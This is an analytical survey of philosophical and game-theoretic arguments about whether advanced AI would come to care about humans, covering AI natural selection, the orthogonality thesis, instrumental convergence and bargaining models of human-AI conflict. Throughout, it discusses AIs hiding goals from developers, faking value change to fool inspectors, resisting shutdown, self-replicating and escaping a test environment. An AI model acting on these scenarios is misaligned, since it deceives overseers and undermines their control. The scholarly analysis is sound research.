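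Hendrycks replies that anyone who relies on moral progress to make AIs safe has to accept that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that an AI that knows them will act on them. Even if each claim were 70% likely given the ones before it, all three together would be only about 34% likely. He especially doubts that moral truths would be good for humans. A utilitarian AI might replace humans with AIs that could be happy using less space and energy. A Kantian AI would not lie to people or kill them, but might do little to help them flourish.

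### Natural selection among AIs

An AI's concern for people may have to come from the process that makes it, and Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that this process will increasingly be natural selection. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AIs differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies copy the designs that succeed.

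Hendrycks expects this to favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI may seldom break the law, but it will do better when breaking the law is profitable and safe, and other companies will copy it. An AI will also tend to last longer if its company can't switch it off without disrupting the business. Hendrycks thinks that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, less altruistic ones will outcompete them.

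Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or not letting them reproduce. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Developers decide which AIs to release and which to abandon, and have strong reasons to abandon any that seem deceitful or hungry for power. Boudry and Friederich therefore liken AI development to domestication. They caution that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army might select AIs for lethality.

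Boudry and Friederich also deny that commercial competition has to make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators set standards. But they acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and engineers don't fully understand how it works.

The comparison with dogs is a good answer to the claim that competition by itself produces selfishness. It is a weaker reason to expect AIs that care about us, because breeders can select only for what they can observe, and an AI that understood how developers were selecting it might hide its aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Their reply holds for a drive to survive for its own sake, but an AI that wanted only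 to make paperclips would also have a reason to hide that goal from developers who might change it. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside because natural selection would not have caused them. That is fair in a paper about evolution, but it doesn't make the cases less dangerous.

### How close AIs are to breeding on their own

Both sides agree that AIs would be dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They fear that AI is moving from the breeder scenario towards the ecosystem one.

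In passages that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they object that selecting AIs for intelligence affects whether developers can control them, unlike breeding farm animals for traits such as milk and fur. They add that trying to wipe out feral AIs could breed hardier ones, as antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. Boudry answers that programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. He thinks AIs will probably go feral at some point, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AIs helping to hunt down the feral ones.

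Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers can test only how an AI behaves and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged dogs by their behaviour, without knowing any genetics. But a badly bred dog can hurt only a few people, so breeders could learn from their mistakes without causing great harm.

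More basically, Boudry claims that AIs have no drives. In his view, evolved creatures want to survive in every situation, whereas an AI has only the narrow goals that people give it and will otherwise sit idle forever. This describes a chatbot better than it describes an agent that works for hours unsupervised. A reader of his essay cited an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents could do this without an evolved instinct because they had a task and the ability to pursue it.

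The two sides disagree less about policy. Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AIs.

### Hinton's maternal AI

Keeping AIs from becoming selfish would not make them care about people. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, wants developers to build in concern for people. He says in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, that AIs now mainly try to achieve whatever goals people give them. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) describes his alternative to an obedient assistant as an AI that resembles a mother looking after a helpless baby. The comparison is attractive because a mother is far more capable than her baby, yet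 its crying can make her get up at night.

In nature, Hamilton's rule explains much of a mother's devotion to her child, since the two have a relatedness of 1/2. Parental care is also selective. Male lions kill cubs that other males have fathered, which accounts for about a quarter of cub deaths. An AI would have no such kinship with people, but an instinct to care doesn't always need kinship once it exists. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the hosts feed the chicks as their own. So a developer who managed to give an AI a parent's concern might be able to direct it at humans. However, selection favours hosts that throw the cuckoo's egg out, and if AIs ever began to compete without supervision, it might favour those that lost their concern for us.

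Cognitive scientists have disputed Hinton's proposal, and TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) presents the dispute as partly about whether AI is a new kind of being or a tool for prediction. Hinton himself questioned whether a protective drive would last in an AI that could rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). Even if the drive did last, people might not want to be looked after like babies forever.

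### Raising an AI

Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, reverse the roles, with humans as the parents and AI as the child. They think an advanced AI may become a "subject", a being with a continuing identity that can think for itself and develop its own norms. They expect such an AI to rebel against permanent control, so they recommend that developers guide it firmly at first and then gradually hand over decisions, negotiating each step. They hope it will come to hold good values as its own, as children do when parents explain rules as well as enforcing them.

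Mossakowski and Grass begin their discussion of why cooperation might last with a model by the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who treats the first meeting of humans and a powerful AI as a stag hunt. Each could destroy the other, but both would prefer peace. Suppose, for example, that mutual peace is worth 4 to each side, attacking a peaceful opponent 3, mutual attack 1, and being attacked while peaceful 0. If the other side will keep the peace with probability p, peace is worth 4p and attacking is worth 3p + (1 − p), so peace is better when p is above one half. Fear alone could therefore lead to a war that neither side wanted. Totschnig concludes that humans should surrender first, provided the AI is reasonably likely to be well disposed. Mossakowski and Grass find this model too static, because it gives each side a single move and leaves humans no way to show they are willing to cooperate.

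Mossakowski and Grass look instead to the Berge equilibrium, in which each player does whatever is best for the other. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player always raises the other's payoff by cooperating, so both cooperate and get 3. They say this requires three conditions, and that present AI development meets none of them.

- Transparency: each side must know what the other wants, but even developers can't read an AI's goals reliably.
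- Mutual modelling: each must believe that the other is trying to benefit it, but AIs have no reason to think that humans are trying to maximise AI welfare.
- Trust: each must be able to detect defection and make it costly, but an AI has no means of dealing with humans who break their word.

These conditions would not always be enough. If Hester and Lester each cared only about how much money the other received, both would give, and each would end up with $19 instead of $20. Mossakowski and Grass put more hope in an AI that follows its own moral norms whatever the payoff, because humans could not enforce an agreement on an AI that had surpassed them.

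Their practical evidence comes from Cade, a system of several agents built on Anthropic's model Claude, which emailed them after they posted an earlier version of the paper. Over about three months, its operator went from approving everything it sent to mostly observing. Cade kept a record of occasions when its training pulled it away from positions it had stated. It drifted from its position six times without noticing and kept to it once. This shows that someone can run an AI this way, but one system's reports about itself are weak evidence that it has developed values of its own.

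The comparison with children also assumes a starting point that an AI may lack. Parents can teach a child to be fair partly because evolution gave most children some capacity for sympathy and guilt. Mossakowski and Grass suggest that an AI's design and early training might provide something similar. If they don't, an AI might learn how to negotiate from negotiating with people, but not learn to be fair.

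## Whether reasoning can change what an artificial mind wants

If developers failed to give an AI any concern for people, it might still acquire some by reasoning. A clever enough mind could conclude that people's suffering matters and begin to act on it, as some humans have. The best-known argument against relying on this is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, treats intelligence and final goals (what an agent wants for its own sake) as two axes "along which possible agents can freely vary". On this view, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An AI far cleverer than any human could therefore want only to count the grains of sand on one island.

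Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than that. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still be brilliant at planning his life around the preference.

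The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be unintelligent would not remain intelligent for long.

The thesis fits well with Hume's view that belief alone can't move anyone to act, but Bostrom argued that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An AI's moral beliefs might motivate it, but less strongly than its other desires. It might be very intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Or engineers might build a mind so unlike ours that it had nothing like beliefs or desires. Even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, an AI might plan very well without that kind of understanding.

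This makes the thesis hard to refute, but also more compatible with Kant's view than people often assume, since reason in his fuller sense might still require altruism. Bostrom argues that an agent could lack reason in that sense and still be extremely capable, and its capability is what matters to anyone it might harm.

### Whether such minds can exist

Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, defended a slightly narrower claim in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He excluded goals that are too complicated to use or that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and argued that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

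He began with AIXI, a mathematical description of the best possible agent for maximising whatever reward it is given. No real computer could run AIXI, but suppose it wanted paperclips and set out to design a practical machine that would pursue them. Anyone who thinks that no such machine can exist has to say that AIXI would fail, and that a human society determined to build one would fail even after a million years of well-funded work.

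Armstrong then argued that if people can build an AI as capable as a human, they can presumably give it any goal that some human has had, from a saint's to a serial killer's. To give it a goal that no human has had, they could combine a capable planner whose overriding goal is to survive with a simple program that erases the planner if it stops pursuing the chosen goal. The threat would change what the planner does without making it less intelligent, just as it would for a person held at gunpoint.

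His best argument about superintelligence involves an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Developers could connect an oracle to a much simpler AI that wanted paperclips. The simpler AI would use the oracle to find the plan that produced the most paperclips and then carry it out, so together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Someone who believes that every superintelligence becomes moral can reply that a moral oracle would refuse to help. But then nobody could ever build an oracle that simply answered questions, which is a surprising claim about a machine that must be good at predicting consequences.

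Armstrong acknowledged that his arguments don't prove the thesis for AIs that people could build. For those, he claimed only that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little.

### Whether such minds are likely

A clever paperclip maximiser could be possible without being likely, just as Georges Perec's novel without the letter "e" tells you very little about the next novel you will pick up. Armstrong noted that the first advanced AIs will come from particular teams, whose methods will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. Bostrom also noted that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including a good one.

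The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that minds may learn to respond to moral considerations as part of learning about the world in general. He cites evidence that psychopaths have other cognitive deficits too. If he is right, an AI would tend to acquire moral abilities as it became generally intelligent. Dung replied in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that being able to tell what is right is different from wanting to do it.

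Dung's evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to earn a numerical reward. They can make a system very good at earning almost any reward, including worthless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. This supports Bostrom's view for systems with narrow tasks. Dung accepted that the broad abilities of a superintelligence might not develop under every reward. It is also harder to say what counts as the final goal of a system trained in other ways.

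### Kornai's attempt to bind an AI by proof

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) hoped to show that Gewirth's proof overrides the orthogonality thesis for any AI able to follow it. He wanted a moral limit as firm as a mathematical one. For example, no AI can construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, because mathematicians have proved that this is impossible. Kornai thought only mathematics could supply such a firm limit, because he estimated that safety from extinction allows at most one error in 10<sup>64</sup> logical operations, while physicists know most constants of nature to only nine or ten digits.

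If the proof succeeds, it applies to any AI that acts for purposes, whatever else it wants. Such an AI might do nothing to help people, but it would have to accept that it must not destroy them. Ethics tied to an AI's reasoning could also last longer than ethics instilled by training, because competition between AIs might erode the goals their developers gave them but would presumably favour those that reasoned better.

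Kornai made his conclusion depend on a formal proof. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller have since supplied one, but it includes the disputed step from what is good for one agent to what ought to be the case. Kornai's comparison with geometry also has an important flaw. Nobody can square the circle, even if they want to, but an AI that accepted Gewirth's conclusion could still kill people. It would be contradicting itself, but Kornai admitted that people do that all the time and still function well enough.

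He also worried that an AI might not recognise humans as agents. Someone who believes the old myth that goldfish have a three-second memory may see little reason to respect a goldfish's freedom, and a superintelligence might underestimate us in the same way.

### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) claim in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, requires general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to step back from a task and consider whether it is worth doing. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which they accept only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

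Müller and Cannon imagined a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a system expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon asked why it could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Any line between the two kinds of thought seemed arbitrary to them.

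Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the system could have either thought but would have a reason to act only on the first. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would lead to. Switching would normally lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, found that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would have some bias towards preserving them.

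Müller and Cannon could answer that a general intelligence need not have a single fixed goal to use as its standard. People often change what they care about after reflection. Häggström acknowledged that his reply is partly circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. Dung suggested that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which they don't revise, but that seems too narrow an account of what people want for its own sake. Still, the argument that AI is dangerous requires only a serious chance that a superintelligence would keep a bad goal, and its ability to reconsider does not remove that chance.

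Häggström also noted that moral knowledge would make every superintelligence good only if objective moral truths exist, every superintelligence could learn them, and each would then act on them. Philosophers dispute each of these conditions.

Even then, as Hendrycks also warned, the truths might not favour humans. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) suggests that superintelligences designed to be friendly might discover a higher purpose and reluctantly set us aside. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's later work in which the right thing to do is turn as much matter as possible into whatever feels the most pleasure. Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for ourselves and giving up the other galaxies.

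There may be only a limited number of goals on which a reflective AI could settle, an idea Häggström credits to Armstrong. This is a middle position between the view that reflection would lead every AI to one true morality and the view that an AI could settle on any goal. Developers would then have to start an AI close enough to a good goal for its own reasoning to lead it there.

### An AI that has to work out its own goal

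In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Steve Petersen (2016) gave perhaps the strongest argument that a superintelligence would become moral, and he based most of it on claims Bostrom accepts. He began with the fact that programmers can't fully specify a complicated goal. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is vague about whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper, or clips that nobody will ever use because the AI has turned all the people and paper into more clips. The AI would have to work out the answers, and so learn part of its own final goal.

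It is hard to see how an AI could correct its own final goal. If it corrects the goal by some further standard, that standard was its real final goal. If it has no further standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen returned to this problem in *Machines learning values* (2020). His earlier paper proposes that the AI could aim for coherence, adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond revision. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they really want from life.

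Coherent plans require an agent to cooperate with its future selves. For software that can copy itself, there may be no sharp difference between a future self and a separate descendant that carries on the same project. Bostrom called such a chain, held together by its goals, a "teleological thread". Petersen extended the thread backwards to the AI's designers. An AI built to make paperclips would recognise that its designers wanted them for holding paper together, and would use this to guide its own goal. The designers' goals are connected with other people's in the same way, so the AI would end up trying to make everyone's goals cohere. Petersen thought that trying to do this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

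The first half of this argument is good, since an AI with a vague goal does have to interpret it. The step back to the designers is much weaker. Members of a thread belong together because they share a goal, and it isn't clear that an AI shares one with designers who would be horrified by its interpretation. Petersen would answer that an AI still working out its goal can't yet tell whose goals it shares. But the AI could settle on a different goal that was equally coherent. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who consistently tries to cause as much suffering as possible.

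Petersen's argument also doesn't cover an AI with a simple, exact goal, such as copying one clip in a specified alloy. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. His summary of the argument has six steps. If each were equally likely given the ones before it, a 30% chance for all six would mean about 82% for each, so someone can find every step plausible and still expect the conclusion to be false.

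### Three routes from intelligence to kindness

Yamakawa (2024), in *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism*, is more hopeful. Yamakawa thinks a superintelligence could realistically develop universal altruism, meaning that it would value all sentient beings whether or not they are useful to it. It might do so to survive within a society, or as a result of exploring values for itself.

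In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) distinguished three ways intelligence might lead to better behaviour. They judged each insufficient or unlikely unless developers deliberately prepared for it.

The most direct reason for an AI to treat people well is that doing so helps it get something else it wants. Yamakawa's first pathway also starts from this reason, since an AI that depends on a society has to get along with its members. Like other arguments from self-interest, this one gives the AI no reason to treat someone well if that person can't affect its survival.

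An AI might instead acquire a disposition to be kind that lasts even when kindness no longer benefits it. Gauthier hoped for something like this in people. Such a disposition would connect Yamakawa's concern for survival with real altruism, but the AI would need a reason to acquire it rather than merely appear to have it.

The remaining route is for an AI to come to value human welfare for its own sake. Yamakawa's second pathway and Petersen's argument both lead to this outcome. Cannon reports Fox's view that neither simple nor complex goals necessarily produce benevolence. Müller and Cannon point out that Fox and Shulman took AIXI as their model of intelligence. AIXI cannot revise its reward, so a mind like it could not come to value human welfare in this way. Fox and Shulman's conclusion is less secure for a mind that has to work out its goals as it goes along.

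### Changing one's goals to win trust

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe how an AI might have selfish reasons to give itself a lasting concern for people's wishes. In their story, an AI wants only paperclips, and its programmers fear that it will eventually kill them. It could promise not to, but they know it would break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function, the measure of how much it wants each outcome, to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes. It later includes the wishes of the rest of humanity. It makes these changes because it expects them to lead to more paperclips than if it were switched off.

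An AI would normally change its own goals only if it expected the change to serve its old goals better, cared how others would treat it, and could let them see at least some of its new goals. It would usually prefer to pretend to have changed. Suppose it could make 100 tonnes of paperclips if it cared about nothing else, and 50 if it gave half its resources to people. Its programmers will switch it off unless it seems to have changed. If they have a chance c of detecting a pretence, an AI that pretends can expect to make 100 × (1 − c) tonnes. Really changing would yield 50 tonnes, so it is better only if c is above 50%.

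If the AI gave people only a tenth of its resources, really changing would be better once c was above 10%. So even fairly poor inspectors might give an AI a reason to care about people a little. That reason would weaken as the AI became better at deceiving the inspectors.

Miller and colleagues present this as an exception to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, in which intelligence and goals can vary freely in any environment. A more intelligent AI would better understand how changing its goals could win allies, so its intelligence would affect its goals. This exception does not rule out the weaker form, which requires only that nearly every combination of intelligence and goals be possible in some environment. For example, an AI far stronger than everyone around it would not need to win their trust.

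### Whether altruism adopted for gain would last

In the story, the AI eventually becomes strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It first came to care about people for a selfish reason and now cares about them for their own sake. Häggström's argument about keeping one's goals now also works in people's favour, because the AI would judge any proposal to stop caring about people partly by how the change would affect them.

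The change could still be reversed. Before giving up its old goal, the AI might have hidden a program to restore it later, then erased its memory of doing so. The AI in the story spends considerable effort searching for such a program.

An AI could also give up its concern for people in later bargains. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that agree to value both things equally. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Both calculate that peace would produce enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips. So the former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips after two changes it made willingly.

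An AI built to make paperclips could refuse any change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. But this would protect the paperclips without protecting people, and might make new partners trust the AI less. If many AIs were competing to survive, each might have to give up almost everything it valued except whatever made it an attractive ally. Altruism adopted for gain can outlast the gain, but it seems much more likely to last in an AI that faces no further pressure to change.

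### Accepting an argument without acting on it

Suppose an AI manages a shipping fleet, and its only final goal is for as many containers as possible to arrive on time. Someone gives it a sound argument that it ought not to work crews so hard that they get injured. The AI checks every step and agrees.

The AI might use what it has learned to predict more accurately when regulators will complain, or to write an excellent ethics policy for the company. It would reduce the crews' hours if injuries were causing delays. But if overworking them gets more containers in on time, it has no reason to stop. It could change itself to care about the crews, but it would judge that change by its effect on deliveries and decide against it.

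A Humean would find no fault in this reasoning. A Kantian would call the AI irrational, like Korsgaard's patient who knows that she needs the medicine and doesn't take it. Moral internalists believe that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. Dung reports that about 41% of the specialists in a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards internalism. An internalist might say that the AI doesn't really judge that it ought to stop and is only using the word "ought" as other people do. As Dung points out, the AI's victims would be harmed either way.

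The argument would have changed the crews' hours at once if the AI had also wanted to do whatever it had most reason to do. It might also have done so if the AI's goal had still been unsettled, as in Petersen's account. So the effect of such an argument on a real AI depends largely on whether that AI is more like the fleet manager or more like an AI whose goal is still unsettled.

### What observation could settle

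Bostrom's thesis is about possible minds, so good behaviour by existing AIs could not refute it, but observation can help show what is likely. If intelligence barely constrains goals, developers should be able to train equally capable copies of one model to pursue very different goals, including pointless or cruel ones. Getting better at moral argument should not by itself make any of them behave better. If Petersen is right, copies that start with vague goals should grow more alike in their concern for people as they become more capable. If Railton is right, it should be hard to train a copy to be cruel without damaging its other abilities.

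Researchers could also give each copy a sound argument against its goal and see whether it acts on the argument when doing so requires a sacrifice and nobody seems to be watching. Its written response would not be enough evidence, since the fleet manager would write all the right things.

Even if an argument changed a model's behaviour, the model might only be imitating the people in its training data, who often give way to a moving speech. Giving other copies of the model an equally eloquent argument with a serious mistake in it would help test this. If both arguments changed the models' behaviour to the same extent, the models would be easy to persuade, but by something other than reason.

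## Whether cooperation lasts once an AI no longer needs humans

An AI that no argument could persuade to care about people might still cooperate with them while it needed them. The arguments from self-interest and from trade both depend on that need, or on people's ability to retaliate. But an AI that kept improving might eventually need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. Its treatment of people would then depend partly on whether they still had anything it wanted.

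### Why an AI would want what people have

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost any advanced AI would have these tendencies unless its designers counteracted them. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. Like the Go program that Müller and Cannon imagined, it would have reasons to stop people from switching it off and to rob banks, in its case to pay for chess tutors. If one person kept trying to unplug it, it would have a reason to stop that person permanently.

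Omohundro listed trade as one way an AI might get other people's resources, alongside manipulation, theft, domination and murder. An AI that wanted only to win at chess would choose whichever worked best.

Even an AI with a modest goal might keep using resources after achieving it. Bostrom considered an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the AI would keep checking if it had no better use for the resources. An AI whose goal concerned only one small region of space could similarly use the rest of the universe to build computers and defences.

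Bostrom warned against relying on such an AI's cooperation. An AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi might work with people for as long as that produced the most digits, but its behaviour would change at once if it expected to calculate more by destroying humanity.

Gallow's agents with randomly chosen desires tended to preserve those desires and leave less to chance, but they had no general tendency to seek survival or resources. This result is a fair objection to the claim that nearly every possible goal leads to a struggle over resources. It is less reassuring about the AIs companies will build, because companies don't choose goals at random. They want AIs that can finish long, difficult projects, and more resources help with most of those.

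### Why two sides that prefer peace may still fight

War is destructive, so two sides that want the same resources would usually do better to agree on a division that reflects who would probably win. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, used this idea, known as the bargaining model of war, to ask when humans and AIs would fail to agree. He considered AIs with roughly as much power as humans and conflicting goals.

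Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each can then expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of the original total from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40%.

Humans and an AI may still fight if they disagree about the odds. If each side thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects to get 52% of the total from war, and no division can give both of them that much. Goldstein thought such disagreements were unusually likely between humans and AIs. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into its chance of winning a war, and there has been no such war to learn from. Each side also has a reason to bluff. Some people may feel certain of winning because they don't believe an AI could be a serious opponent.

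Even if both sides agree on their odds of winning a war, they may fight because those odds are about to change. Suppose there is one unit of resources to divide now and another later. Humans have a 90% chance of winning a war now, but would have only a 10% chance later. A war now would destroy a fifth of both units, and the winner would keep the rest, so fighting now is worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 to humans. If they wait, the AI could expect to get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a war over the second unit. It will accept no less than that in a deal, which leaves humans at most 0.28. Even if the AI gave them the whole first unit, they would end up with only 1.28, so they attack.

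Both sides would do better if the AI could bind itself to leave humans 0.8 of each unit. Humans would then get 1.6, and the AI would get 0.4 instead of the 0.16 it can expect from war. But humans have little reason to trust a promise that the AI will soon be strong enough to break. An AI that foresaw an attack by humans might also strike first.

Goldstein expected large and sudden shifts in power, because AIs can gain abilities abruptly and may help to improve themselves. Some bargains would also shift power. An AI would become weaker if it accepted an off-switch and stronger if it won the right to improve itself, so disputes over either have no obvious compromise.

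Goldstein also thinks that a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's civilians because each side has its own to protect. An AI might have no civilians, and its data centres might be in human cities. His suggestions include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have borders to respect. The cap seems the most promising, since an AI's commitments would be easier to believe if it weren't about to become much stronger.

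Goldstein set aside AIs far more powerful than humans, which he compared to people stepping on anthills. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of the resources, it would reject any peaceful division that gave it less than about 98%. The two sides could still avoid war, but humans would get at most 2%.

### A peace that leaves people worse off

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks when a peaceful bargain would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Bargaining doesn't guarantee this result, because it assures each side only of getting at least its disagreement point, which is what it would have without a deal. If an AI could take people's land whenever talks failed, they might accept a deal that left them poorer than they were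 before AI.

In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Five quantities matter most.

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Independence (θ) | The fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep without human help, from 0 to 1 |
| Share humans need (x) | The share of resources that would leave people as well off as before AI |
| Costs humans can impose (γ) | What the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
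| Care (α) | The weight the AI gives to human welfare as opposed to its own goal, from 0 to 1 |
| Capability (κ) | How much the AI can produce towards its goal with all the resources |

The share of resources people need can fall as technology improves. If AI makes the resources people use ten times as productive, people need only a tenth as much to live as well as before.

Suppose an AI that doesn't care about people could make 100 paperclips if it had all the resources and human help. With an independence of 0.8, it could make 80 without any help. If it left people a tenth of the resources and they went on helping, it could make 90, so it would gain by keeping them. With an independence of 0.95, it could make 95 by itself and would do better to take everything. Provided that a tenth is also enough to keep people working, exchange can leave them as well off as before only if

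θ < 1 − x,

which here means that independence has to be below 0.9.

Greater capability doesn't change this condition by itself. An AI ten times as capable, with an independence of 0.8, would make 900 paperclips with people and 800 without. The danger is that a more capable AI would probably also be more independent, since it could run the mines, factories and power stations it now needs people to run. Mohseni assumes this without proving it, and acknowledges that new kinds of human work might keep appearing.

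Comparative advantage doesn't remove the problem either. It ensures that people add something to what the AI can produce, but in this example they have to add more than a tenth of that amount.

### Who gets the gains from exchange

Even an AI with an independence well below 0.9 might not give people their tenth of the resources. If it could dictate the terms, and refusing would leave people even worse off, it would give them only enough to keep them working. If a twentieth were enough, people would have about 62% of their pre-AI welfare on Mohseni's measure.

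Competition between AIs for human help would raise people's share, but never above 1 − θ, because an AI that had to give up more would do better alone. Competition between people would lower their share, because if several groups could supply the same thing, the AI could deal with whichever asked for least, and each group would get only what it could have had without a deal.

Some people might therefore do well while most did badly. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the supply of computing. This group stays as well off as before until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. For everyone else to stay as well off, the AI's care weight must be 0.81 even when its independence is only 0.5. Much of this gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, but both assumptions are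 plausible for people whose work others could easily do.

### Making it expensive to mistreat people

People might also protect themselves by being able to damage something the AI values. With this added, an uncaring AI would agree to leave people as well off as before only if

x < 1 − θ + γ.

For a fully independent AI, θ is 1, so γ must be greater than x. If people need a tenth of the resources, for example, they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. Being able to destroy 20 units of output would be enough against an AI that could produce 100 units, but an AI that could produce 1,000 would lose only 2%. To stay safe this way, people would have to increase the amount they could destroy as fast as the AI increased the amount it could produce.

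Such threats might keep the peace, but Mohseni doesn't count the result as mutualism, because the AI would be better off if there were no people.

### How much an independent AI would have to care

If an AI doesn't need people and they can't hurt it, only its concern for them can leave them as well off as before. By giving them the share x, the AI gives up κ × x of its own output. In return, it gets the human welfare it cares about. Mohseni measures welfare before AI as about 0.63. The AI weighs its own output by 1 − α and human welfare by α, so it can gain from leaving people that share only if

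α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × κ × x.

Rearranging gives

α > κx/(κx + 0.63).

If people need a tenth of the resources and capability is 100, the AI gives up 10 units, so α must be above 10/10.63, or about 0.94. At a capability of 1,000, it gives up 100 units and α must be above 0.99. These minimums hold no matter how the two sides bargain. If the AI could dictate the terms, the thresholds would be slightly higher, at about 0.96 and 0.996.

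Mohseni warns that such figures mean little by themselves because they depend on the units. Counting paperclips in dozens instead of individually would change them all. But whatever the units, the required care approaches 1 if the AI can do more and more with the resources people need while the value of those resources to people stays the same.

The required care stays below 1 if human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability. Suppose both reach 1,000. People then need only a thousandth of the resources, and the AI gives up 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 unit of output by leaving those resources to them. The required care is 1/1.63, or about 0.61, and stays there as long as the two grow together. If the AI could dictate the terms, the figure would be 0.73. Mohseni doubts that human productivity could keep up forever, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts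 only so far.

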